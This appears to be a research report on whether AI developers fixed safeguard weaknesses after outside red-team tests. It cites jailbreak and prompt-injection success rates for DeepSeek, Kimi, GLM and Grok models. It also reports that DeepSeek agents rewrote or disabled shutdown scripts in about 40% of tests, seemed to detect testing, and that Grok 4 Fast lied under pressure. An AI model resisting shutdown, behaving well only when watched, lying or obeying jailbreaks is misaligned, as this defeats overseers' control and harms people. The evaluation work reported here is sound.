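Cisco described its method as similar to the one in AI Defense, a product it sells, and its summary urged companies to use safeguards from someone other than the model's developer. Enkrypt AI, SplxAI and Holistic AI also sell protection or oversight, so all four companies have a reason to choose severe tests and alarming headlines.

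That interest doesn't obviously favour one developer over another. A company selling protection has reason to want every model to fail, and these companies also published poor results for American models, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5. So their interests are a better reason to doubt how high the rates are than which model did worse.

CAISI may have an interest in unfavourable findings about Chinese models, given its mandate to evaluate them and the Commerce Secretary's talk of "adversary AI". The NIST press release on DeepSeek also calls CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with American developers.

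CAISI's later work is somewhat reassuring. In its 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop those on which DeepSeek did well, though this commitment covered only tests of ability, not security. CAISI also reported V4 Pro's lower costs and found that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. An institute that wanted only to embarrass Chinese developers would be unlikely to publish those results.

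Developers have an interest in the results too. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it was about eight months behind.

### Where the testers agree

The best-supported finding is that DeepSeek's 2025 models were much more willing to answer harmful requests than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Cisco, Enkrypt AI, Adversa AI, Holistic AI, Arrieta and colleagues, CAISI and Anthropic all found differences in that direction. Their methods ranged from four known jailbreaks to more than a thousand automatically generated prompts. Their interests also varied. Some sell protection, one competes with DeepSeek, and one is part of the US government. The academics had ties to OpenAI but weren't selling protection.

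The gap CAISI found is the hardest to explain away. NIST doesn't say how many requests the 94% and 8% figures are based on. Even with only 50 requests for each, the confidence intervals would be about 83% to 99% and 2% to 19%, which are far from overlapping. Grading errors could create this gap between two equally vulnerable models only if the grader flagged almost everything from one and almost nothing from the other. Designing attacks for the American models or removing their filters might raise their 8%.

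There is still little evidence that DeepSeek's models were worse than other open-weight models. The hijacking ratio of 12 should be treated with more caution than the jailbreak result because it comes from CAISI alone.

SplxAI and Holistic AI agree that jailbreaks almost always worked on Grok 4 when it had no system prompt. Fitoussy and Zhang found a lower rate, but they and SplxAI agree that Grok 4 was easier to misuse than Anthropic's models when it had no added protection. They disagree about how Grok 4 compares with GPT-5. Fitoussy and Zhang rated more than twice as many of Grok 4's answers harmful as GPT-5's, while SplxAI gave Grok 4 much better scores than GPT-5 when both had a basic system prompt.

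## Did DeepSeek and other open-weight developers strengthen their safeguards afterwards?

DeepSeek made its flagship model safer in August 2026, about a year and a half after the first bad results for R1, but the new safeguards still weakened badly under a determined attack. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, added protections that outside testers soon got past. There is no public sign that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, fixed a weakness that British and American government testers reported days before the company was due to release a model's weights.

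### Four checks for a real response

If a developer releases a safer model after a bad test result, that doesn't prove it was responding to the result. These companies release a new model every few months, and each differs from the last in many ways. Four checks help distinguish a response from a coincidence.

The simplest requirement is that the change must come long enough after the finding for the developer to have retrained the model or built a filter.

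The change also has to address what testers found. If they report that jailbreaks work, making the model refuse more harmful requests made without a jailbreak doesn't solve the problem.

The developer's own account of what it changed is also useful, because outsiders can check it. But it isn't proof, since companies have reasons to present themselves favorably. They also seldom credit their critics, so a developer's silence isn't strong evidence that it did nothing.

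Finally, someone can retest the new version with the same kind of attack. Ideally, the same tester would use the same requests, because rates from different testers aren't comparable. Only a retest measures whether the safeguards got stronger, though the other checks help show why.

Some fixes are easy to judge. When researchers told DeepSeek privately that they had extracted its chatbot's system prompt, the company then repaired that specific flaw. A model's tendency to answer harmful requests is a matter of degree, so it takes more evidence to show that a company has fixed it.

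### DeepSeek's later models of 2025

DeepSeek released R1-0528 four months after Cisco's study, which was enough time to retrain the model's refusals. The new model still answered 94% of openly malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test, though CAISI used a different attack from Cisco's.

DeepSeek's safeguards may have improved slightly at first. CAISI rated R1-0528 as more secure than the original R1, and it seems to have refused a few more of Anthropic's biology questions. But CAISI rated V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August 2025, as less secure than R1-0528. A company working steadily on security would probably not have released a less secure model within three months, so the changes look more like side effects of training for other purposes.

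DeepSeek's main published work on safety appeared the following month, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It added details of R1's safety training and testing that the January version lacked. Publishing these details didn't strengthen the model, because that training took place before R1's release and Cisco's software had already defeated it.

The researchers admitted that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for explosives, which matches what the security companies had found. As a remedy, they tested a separate "risk control system", which doesn't come with the weights. Peer review may explain the new material better than the bad headlines do, since a journal's reviewers, unlike a security company, can insist on a safety section.

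### V4 Pro in April 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its next flagship model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI published an evaluation of it on 1 May, seven months after its report on DeepSeek's earlier models. The new evaluation covered capability and cost but included no results on jailbreaks or hijacking, the two tests on which DeepSeek had done worst, so it does not show whether DeepSeek had fixed those weaknesses.

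It did show how much ability a jailbreak would unlock. These are some of CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and for GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
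| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software faults | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |

The hacking score for V4 Pro is an estimate from part of the test. CAISI combined nine such benchmarks using a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The odds of success are then e^(θ − δ), so the ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

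V4 Pro was far behind at hacking but close on science questions, so a jailbreak would give someone a good deal of knowledge in a subject like chemistry.

Ten days later, FAR.AI published the safeguards test that CAISI's page lacked. For *Security Stress Test*, its researchers sent V4 Pro requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, using DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every request that they made directly. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak:

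| Type of jailbreak | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| One already public, made for DeepSeek's V3.2 | 100% | 15 minutes |
| Pretending to have special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Planting text at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak is the most damaging result. Somebody had shared it on social media when V3.2 was DeepSeek's current model, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. It also needed only an ordinary user's access, while the other two required settings available only through the API. A developer that tracked public jailbreaks of its own products would have known about this one. FAR.AI concluded that any updates to the safeguards had failed to address a known weakness, which is hard to dispute.

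The perfect record on direct requests is a limited advance. The original R1 seems to have refused nearly all of the ordinary harmful requests in Holistic AI's audit, so failing to refuse them was never DeepSeek's main problem. R1 did answer most of Anthropic's specialist questions about biological weapons, and V4 Pro's refusals in FAR.AI's test may reflect an improvement there. But Anthropic and FAR.AI used different questions, so their results don't show how large any improvement was.

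FAR.AI ran its attacks through the API in May 2026. DeepSeek's researchers had written that a risk control system made R1 safer. If that system covered the API at the time, it didn't stop these attacks. If it protected only the chat app, anyone could avoid it by paying for the API.

CAISI's next report, in July, compared GLM-5.2 with other models, including DeepSeek V4. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared more robust to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, and answered fewer sensitive biology questions. So by mid-2026 DeepSeek was behind at least one Chinese competitor on the weaknesses CAISI had found in its models the year before.

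### The August version of V4 Pro

DeepSeek replaced the preview with a finished version, V4 Pro 0813, in August 2026. It then paid an outside group, Concordia AI, to test that version, which it isn't known to have done for any earlier model. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), appeared on 26 November.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, tested DeepSeek's August and April versions alongside Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that DeepSeek's safety had "improved substantially". This is the closest thing to a proper retest of DeepSeek, because the same tester compared an old version with a new one.

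The improvement has limits. When Concordia AI attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapted to its defences, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Adding guardrails (protections outside the model) raised scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. If those drops were measured without guardrails, a subject that lost 65 points regained at most 47.

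Concordia AI found that, with guardrails on, the August version was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models, but that it broke safety rules much more often with guardrails off.

The August version came three months after FAR.AI's test and 18 months after Cisco's, so the timing fits a response to their findings. The changes also partly match those findings, since the August version handles dangerous requests better but is still weakest against jailbreaks, which testers complained of most. The clearest further check would be to run FAR.AI's three attacks on the August version, starting with the one made for V3.2.

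DeepSeek's own explanation for the safety improvement is missing. Its introduction to the model card, as copied on the hosting company FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* page, describes the new version's better performance and greater ability as an agent but does not mention safety. The improvement might be a response to outside criticism, or it might equally come from ordinary refinement between a preview and a finished product.

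According to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026), the Chinese government warned in November that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control. That was too late to have shaped a model released in August, but it was part of the growing pressure on DeepSeek when it published an outside evaluation. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, describes a wider trend in which Tencent had hired two outside groups to review its Hy4 model and Z.ai had worked with Concordia AI in September. DeepSeek may simply have followed its competitors.

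Concordia AI's independence deserves some scrutiny because DeepSeek was its client. The consultancy says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome. These are good terms, though they don't remove the incentive to win repeat business. Still, a consultancy intent on pleasing its client would be unlikely to have published a fall of 65 points.

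### Did DeepSeek's agents become easier to control?

A second Beijing group, Fangcun AI, reached a similar verdict on a smaller model without any money from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report, the group ran 34 tests on V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. It did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Fangcun AI used the public API and had no special access. (It dated its testing from 4 October, almost two weeks before the model's release, so the early runs were presumably of older models.)

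These tests measure whether an agent oversteps its user's instructions or evades oversight, while Cisco and CAISI tested in 2025 whether models would help a criminal who asked. Better results on these tests therefore don't show that DeepSeek fixed the problems found in 2025.

Both Beijing groups tested what an agent does when it learns that it is about to be switched off. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases, or 12% with guardrails. Fangcun AI found that V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The models and tests differed, so the similarity between 40% and 39% is probably a coincidence. The drop to 2% suggests that a clear instruction prevents most of the interference, and that the agent usually interferes because it is trying to finish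 its task.

Both groups warned that the models often appeared to recognise that they were being tested. dnoticias.pt reported that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had found a similar ability in some leading Chinese and Western models, including models from DeepSeek and Meta. An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer than it is. This is a serious reason to doubt the shutdown and blackmail results, which Concordia AI itself advised readers to interpret carefully. It matters less for jailbreaks, where the tester can read the harmful answer and see how useful it is.

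### Outside tests of other open-weight models

Since 2025, outsiders have tested new Chinese open-weight models quickly, but there is no public record that any of them did so before the releases listed here:

| Model | Developer | Release | Outside evaluation published | Days after | Tested safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | 36 | No |
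| V4 Pro (preview) | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | 7 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 8 July 2026 | 22 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hacking only |
| V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 13 August 2026 | Concordia AI, 26 November 2026 | 105 | Yes |

The release dates for the two versions of V4 Pro come from their version numbers. Tencent's Hy4 might belong in a different category because Tencent hired the outside reviewers itself, but it is unclear from the reports whether the reviews took place before the release.

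Little of the work in the table concerns safeguards, and CAISI published no safeguards results for two of the five models. That makes later changes harder to judge, because a retest needs an earlier result for comparison.

### Moonshot AI

CAISI ran no jailbreak or hijacking tests in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. It found the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. The two tied at 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In a test of censorship, the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528's, while its answers in English agreed with 7%. Few people seemed to be using the model, since a month after its release it had a tenth of the downloads that R1 had at the same point.

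The main public result on Moonshot's safeguards before 2026 came from the security company SplxAI. In its July 2025 test, Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, failed to resist more than half of the security attacks even with a basic system prompt.

Moonshot had a better chance to respond to outside testing of Kimi K3 than most developers get. It launched the model on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still change the model before anyone downloaded it. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or attempting other offensive hacking.

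The rest of the assessment tested how dangerous that willingness was. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network was built to be breakable and nobody was defending it, so the institutes concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directed it and gave it initial access.

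In the other test, models had to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any program on the target, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

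These scores can't show whether Kimi K3's safeguards were weaker than American ones, because the institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full capabilities. The finding about Kimi K3's safeguards doesn't depend on that comparison. The institutes said Kimi K3's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run, which suggests they used a service run by someone else. If Moonshot ran that service, any filters on it also failed to stop the hacking.

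Moonshot had four days to act on the safeguards before the weights came out, which is very little time to retrain a model but enough to postpone a release. TechInformed reports that the company released the weights with a technical report and a custom licence. The licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement and others to display Moonshot's branding, but neither condition would restrain a hacker. The TechInformed article repeats the institutes' finding about the safeguards but mentions no fix, and the institutes updated their page on 12 August without recording one. Moonshot could have changed the safeguards without announcing it, and testing the released weights on the same tasks would show whether it did.

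A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also did badly in a test of hijacking, though nobody knows whether the company had tried to improve its resistance. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the hijacking contest, launched a public tracker in late 2026 that tests models from many developers on the same 17 benchmarks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that 64.7% of attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded. The rates for the two best models, both from Google, were 2.3% and 2.5%.

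iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* explains that the Google rates count a model as compromised if any of 15 attacks succeeds. If the same holds for Kimi K3.1 Pro and every attempt were independent, its rate would mean that about one attack in 15 worked, against one in 650 for the best Google model. Real attempts aren't independent, but the gap is much too wide for that to explain.

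### Z.ai

GLM-5.2 is the best evidence that an open-weight developer can do better than DeepSeek did in 2025. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it, whether the instructions were in emails, calendar events or documents. When software searched for new attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This would make sense if Z.ai had trained the model on attacks that were already public.

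It also refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak added. R1-0528 had complied with 94% in the previous year's test, but CAISI had since changed the test and did not claim that the two results were comparable.

GLM-5.2's safeguards did much worse when the request didn't sound malicious. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from the Chrome exploit test, with up to 300 messages for each, and it never refused. With only ten tasks, its true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as 31%, by the same method that gives Cisco's intervals. Even at that rate, its safeguards clearly wouldn't be a reliable barrier to this kind of work.

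People disagree about whether a model should refuse to build exploits. Companies that defend software also build them, to find out whether a flaw is serious, so a model that refuses all exploit work is less useful to them. Anthropic and OpenAI filter requests on their own servers and give vetted defenders fuller access. A developer that publishes weights can't vet users, so its only options are to train the model to refuse everyone, publish a weaker model, or accept that criminals will have it too.

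The biology results are less ambiguous, as GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI noted that the developer, Z.ai, had published no results of its own on hijacking, safeguards or hacking ability, so it had not explained the model's strengths or weaknesses.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), published on 17 August, reports that for its next model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for extra safety testing, but doesn't say who did the testing. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese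 developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI began working with Z.ai the following month, so it wasn't a wholly disinterested judge.

Z.ai's new protections in GLM-5.3 appear to be the clearest response by any of the three developers. GLM-5.3 came out about a month after CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the protections covered the kind of hacking work that GLM-5.2 had never refused, and Z.ai explained them publicly. But CAISI's report hasn't been shown to be the cause. Z.ai was advertising GLM-5.3's hacking ability, so it had reason to expect questions about misuse even without the report.

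The retests found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. A month later the security company Irregular reported, according to Reuters, that GLM-5.3 had refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

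Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for limiting access to models like this, so it had reasons to publicise the result. Irregular's findings were similar, as were CAISI's earlier findings on GLM-5.2. But the comparison with Claude may be uneven, because a tester who downloaded GLM-5.3 would have faced only the refusal training, one of the three protections Z.ai listed, while Claude always comes with its filters.

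That helps Z.ai's reputation more than it helps anyone else, because attackers can download the weights too, and they would get a more capable model than GLM-5.2. Reuters reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release for fear of misuse. The US government's estimate was lower, putting GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

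Fasano and colleagues wrote that the model was released "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". This slightly overstates the case, because some of their techniques failed up to 36% of the time and Z.ai had delayed the release to work on safety. But a protection that fails at least 64% of the time against simple techniques would hardly slow down an attacker who can try again.

### Who will run the next retests?

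CAISI is in the best position to say whether DeepSeek has fixed the problems it found in 2025, because it has the original results and the private tests that produced them. It may no longer be able to say so publicly. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports had stopped appearing, though CAISI did publish an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September.

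Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics might alter or mute the centre's findings and make it lenient towards American companies. For the Chinese models, the more immediate loss is that CAISI now looks unlikely to repeat its jailbreak and hijacking tests on DeepSeek and publish the figures.

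Gray Swan's tracker could fill part of the gap, since it applies the same tests to each new model and the company says it pays for these evaluations itself. It also covers American open-weight models, which CAISI's 2025 report mostly left out. iAfrica reports that an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, so it should have known about the problem.

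## Did xAI change its testing and safeguards afterwards?

xAI changed its practice in several ways. Six weeks after Grok 4's launch it published a model card, and within days it was adding its own safety prompt to API requests for a new model. By April 2026 it had given outsiders an early version of Grok 4.20 to test, and in May it signed an agreement that lets CAISI test its models before release.

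The models did not become steadily safer. In xAI's own tests, hijacking attacks succeeded 2% of the time on Grok 4 and 33% of the time on Grok 4.20, and the company then left that test out of its cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. As of December 2026, no CAISI test of a Grok model appears to be public. (The company now trades as SpaceXAI and uses that name in its newer documents.)

### The Grok 4 card

Grok 4's model card of 20 August 2025 reports much better results than outsiders had in July. xAI sent Grok 4 a large set of requests for help with serious crimes and used another AI model to judge the answers. Grok 4 answered almost none of the plain requests and at most 1% of those with a jailbreak added. SplxAI and Holistic AI had got past its safeguards with 90% or more of their jailbreaks.

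Much of the difference probably comes from the system prompt. By August xAI had added a warning about jailbreaks and a policy of refusing requests that show clear intent to cause serious harm. xAI says Grok 4 reasons about this policy before answering and refuses far more harmful requests as a result. SplxAI's July test supports that explanation, because adding a short system prompt made a very large difference there too.

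xAI also chose its own jailbreaks, and it measured the versions of Grok 4 that were available in August. The card has no figures for the version that went on sale on 9 July.

The refusal results also contained an error. xAI had written that it translated the requests into several languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian, but in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) it disclosed that its earlier cards had covered only the English requests. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. Nobody outside xAI could have caught the mistake, since the requests are private, and the company deserves some credit for reporting it.

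The August card also reports that Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% on the website on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with about 22% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. It didn't say whether those filters were running at launch.

In July, Fortune (2025) quoted Samuel Marks of Anthropic wondering which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. The card lists the evaluations for the August version only. The new refusal policy and jailbreak warning suggest that the results did call for more safeguards.

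xAI has since become quicker with its cards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and the card bears the date 14 July. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the release of Grok 4.6 on 12 August, which is also the date on its card. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) claimed a day later that the model had shipped without one, for the second release in a row. Forkast may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted it later than its date suggests. Either way the delay had shrunk from six weeks to a few days at most.

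### A safety prompt on every request

SplxAI got its worst result by leaving the system prompt blank, as any API customer could. xAI closed that gap in its next model, which writes software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, describes a "fixed system prompt prefix", a reminder of the safety policy that xAI places before every conversation. Any system prompt a customer writes goes after the prefix. xAI trained the model to prioritise the safety policy, then the customer's instructions, then the user's. A customer can therefore add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, but shouldn't be able to lift xAI's own. xAI described the same arrangement for Grok 4 Fast on 19 September.

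With the prefix in place, API users get a model with safety instructions even if they leave the system prompt blank or intend to commit crimes. Of xAI's changes, this one most closely matches an outside finding. It addresses the exact weakness that SplxAI measured, and it came six weeks after SplxAI's report, enough time to write a prompt and train a model to follow it.

xAI's own explanation was technical. xAI wrote that the prefix makes the model less likely to invent policies that don't exist while it reasons, and that it reduces the amount of safety training needed. It didn't mention SplxAI or any other tester. SplxAI doesn't seem to have repeated its test on a later Grok model, so nobody has measured how much the prefix helped against the same attacks.

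The prefix also covers only some kinds of bad behaviour. MASK's 1,000 questions pressure a model to contradict what it believes, and Grok 4 Fast lied on 47% of them even when it could reason first. The deployed prompt contained no instruction to be honest, although xAI had used one for Grok 4 a month earlier. xAI found that adding a few sentences about truthfulness cut the rate to 21%, and recommended that customers who care about honesty add them to their own prompts.

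It is unclear whether the newest models still have the prefix. In the cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, xAI emphasised training the model on examples of good refusals and didn't describe a prefix for API customers. The Grok 4.5 card lists system prompts among the model's protections but doesn't specify whether every API request gets one.

### xAI's results on AgentHarm and AgentDojo

Grok's scores on plain harmful requests are close to zero in nearly every model card, so it is hard to tell from them how the models changed. Two public benchmarks for agents are more informative.

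AgentHarm measures whether an agent will carry out openly malicious tasks for its user, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The benchmark can also be run with jailbreaks, but xAI reports results without them, so its figures show how often Grok complied when the user simply asked.

AgentDojo, the hijacking test that CAISI adapted for its work on DeepSeek, measures how often an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions.

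| Card's date | Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 (API) | 14% | 2% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 8% | 0% |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 14% | 5% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 4% | 1% |
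| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 30% | 33% |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Not reported | Not reported |

Most of the cards report these results as fractions, such as 0.14. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 reports 17.0 and 26.9, which must be percentages, since a rate can't exceed 1.

### Did Grok become easier to hijack?

The hijacking rate fell and then rose again. Attackers succeeded more than a quarter of the time on Grok Code Fast 1, almost never on Grok 4 Fast three weeks later, and a third of the time on Grok 4.20 the following spring. Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast had the same kind of safety prefix, so the prefix alone doesn't prevent hijacking. Differences in training or model size are more likely to explain the gap. The result for Grok Code Fast 1 was particularly bad because coding agents constantly read files that other people have written and can run commands on the user's machine.

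Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 are both flagship models, and their model cards use the same name for the metric. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall between them, because even if each figure came from only 100 attempts, the 95% intervals would not overlap (about 0.2% to 7% for Grok 4 and 24% to 43% for Grok 4.20).

A change in the test is harder to exclude. xAI doesn't name the attacks or the version of AgentDojo it used, and for Grok 4.20 it doesn't describe the system prompt either. Stronger attacks can greatly raise the rate of successful hijacking, as CAISI and UK AISI found with Claude. If xAI switched to stronger attacks between 2025 and 2026, Grok 4.20 might be no easier to hijack than Grok 4. But xAI would have had good reason to mention a much harder test beside a result like this, and it didn't, so Grok 4.20 was probably easier to hijack.

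The AgentHarm comparison is weaker. Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of the tasks and Grok 4 with 14%, but in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the metric changes from "answer rate" to "violation rate" without an explanation, so the grading may have changed too. The same card contains a better comparison. xAI ran an automated audit, in which an AI system builds detailed scenarios to push a model towards bad behaviour, and published results for three models side by side:

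| How often the model cooperated with misuse | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| As an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| With a system prompt that encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

Grok 4.20 did about as well as Grok 4 on ordinary agent scenarios, which suggests that the doubling on AgentHarm comes at least partly from the change of metric. The last row shows a real decline, because Grok 4.20 cooperated with customers' malicious system prompts twice as often as Grok 4 did. xAI attributed this to the newer model being better at following system prompts in general. In 2025 the company had trained its models to rank the safety policy above anything a customer wrote, and by this measure Grok 4.20 followed that ranking less reliably than Grok 4.

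The tables in xAI's model cards are a better guide than the commentary, which xAI reuses. xAI reported a hijacking rate of 2% for Grok 4 and wrote that it observed "robustness to prompt injections with the mitigation". Six days later it used the same words about a rate of 26.9%. The Grok 4.20 card repeats a claim from the Grok 4.1 card that safety training had greatly improved robustness, although the hijacking rate had risen from at most 5% to 33%. It also repeats that Grok does worse than people on a gene-cloning test, although its own table shows Grok 4.20 scoring 67% and people 60%.

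Neither AgentHarm nor AgentDojo appears in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). The company replaced them with its own tests. Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under jailbreak attacks, and with 7.8% of the harmful or ambiguous requests in an internal hacking test. The jailbreak test covers attacks in the user's message or the system prompt, so it doesn't measure what happens when an agent reads a file or email containing malicious instructions. The contents list of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has no section for either benchmark.

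People buy these models to use as agents. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertises Grok 4.6 to American government customers as "built for long-running agents". The latest hijacking rate xAI has published for any flagship model is still 33%.

### What the December 2025 framework requires

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which risks it will measure and what results would hold back a release. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, contains two numerical limits. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions.

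The limit on lying is loose. Grok 4.1 met it, scoring 49% with reasoning and 46% without. Grok Code Fast 1, at 71.9%, and Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, at 63%, would both have failed. xAI had argued that Grok Code Fast 1's score wasn't a serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant.

The biology limit is stricter, but the framework doesn't specify whether it applies to questions that come with an attack. The filter that xAI introduced with Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct questions on restricted biology and 20% of those that included a prompt injection. For chemistry, the rates were 0% and 12%. The filter alone therefore meets the biology limit only if the questions come without an attack, though the model behind it may refuse some of what gets through.

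xAI's framework sets no limit for hijacking, AgentHarm or jailbreaks in general, so Grok 4.20's 33% hijacking rate broke none of the company's published rules. The framework also lets xAI release a model that does badly on a benchmark if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

xAI claims that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without safety training data. That could be true of plain requests, most of which Grok 4 refused in Holistic AI's test, but it gives little reassurance about jailbreaks.

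### Did outsiders test the models before release?

The Grok 4 model card mentions one outside test, of hacking ability, but does not name the tester. The cards for Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 report no outside testing, although xAI wrote that it had done its own safety testing before releasing each of them.

The Grok 4.20 card is the first of these cards to clearly report external safety testing before deployment. xAI wrote that it had given "third-party evaluators" an early version of the model, which implies access before release, although the card gives no dates. The evaluators tested the model's refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and audited it for deception and scheming (secretly pursuing aims that its developers don't want).

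In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reported only that evaluators had tested the model. It didn't name them, give their results, or say whether their testing led to any fixes. By contrast, the American and British institutes published their results when they tested o1 in 2024.

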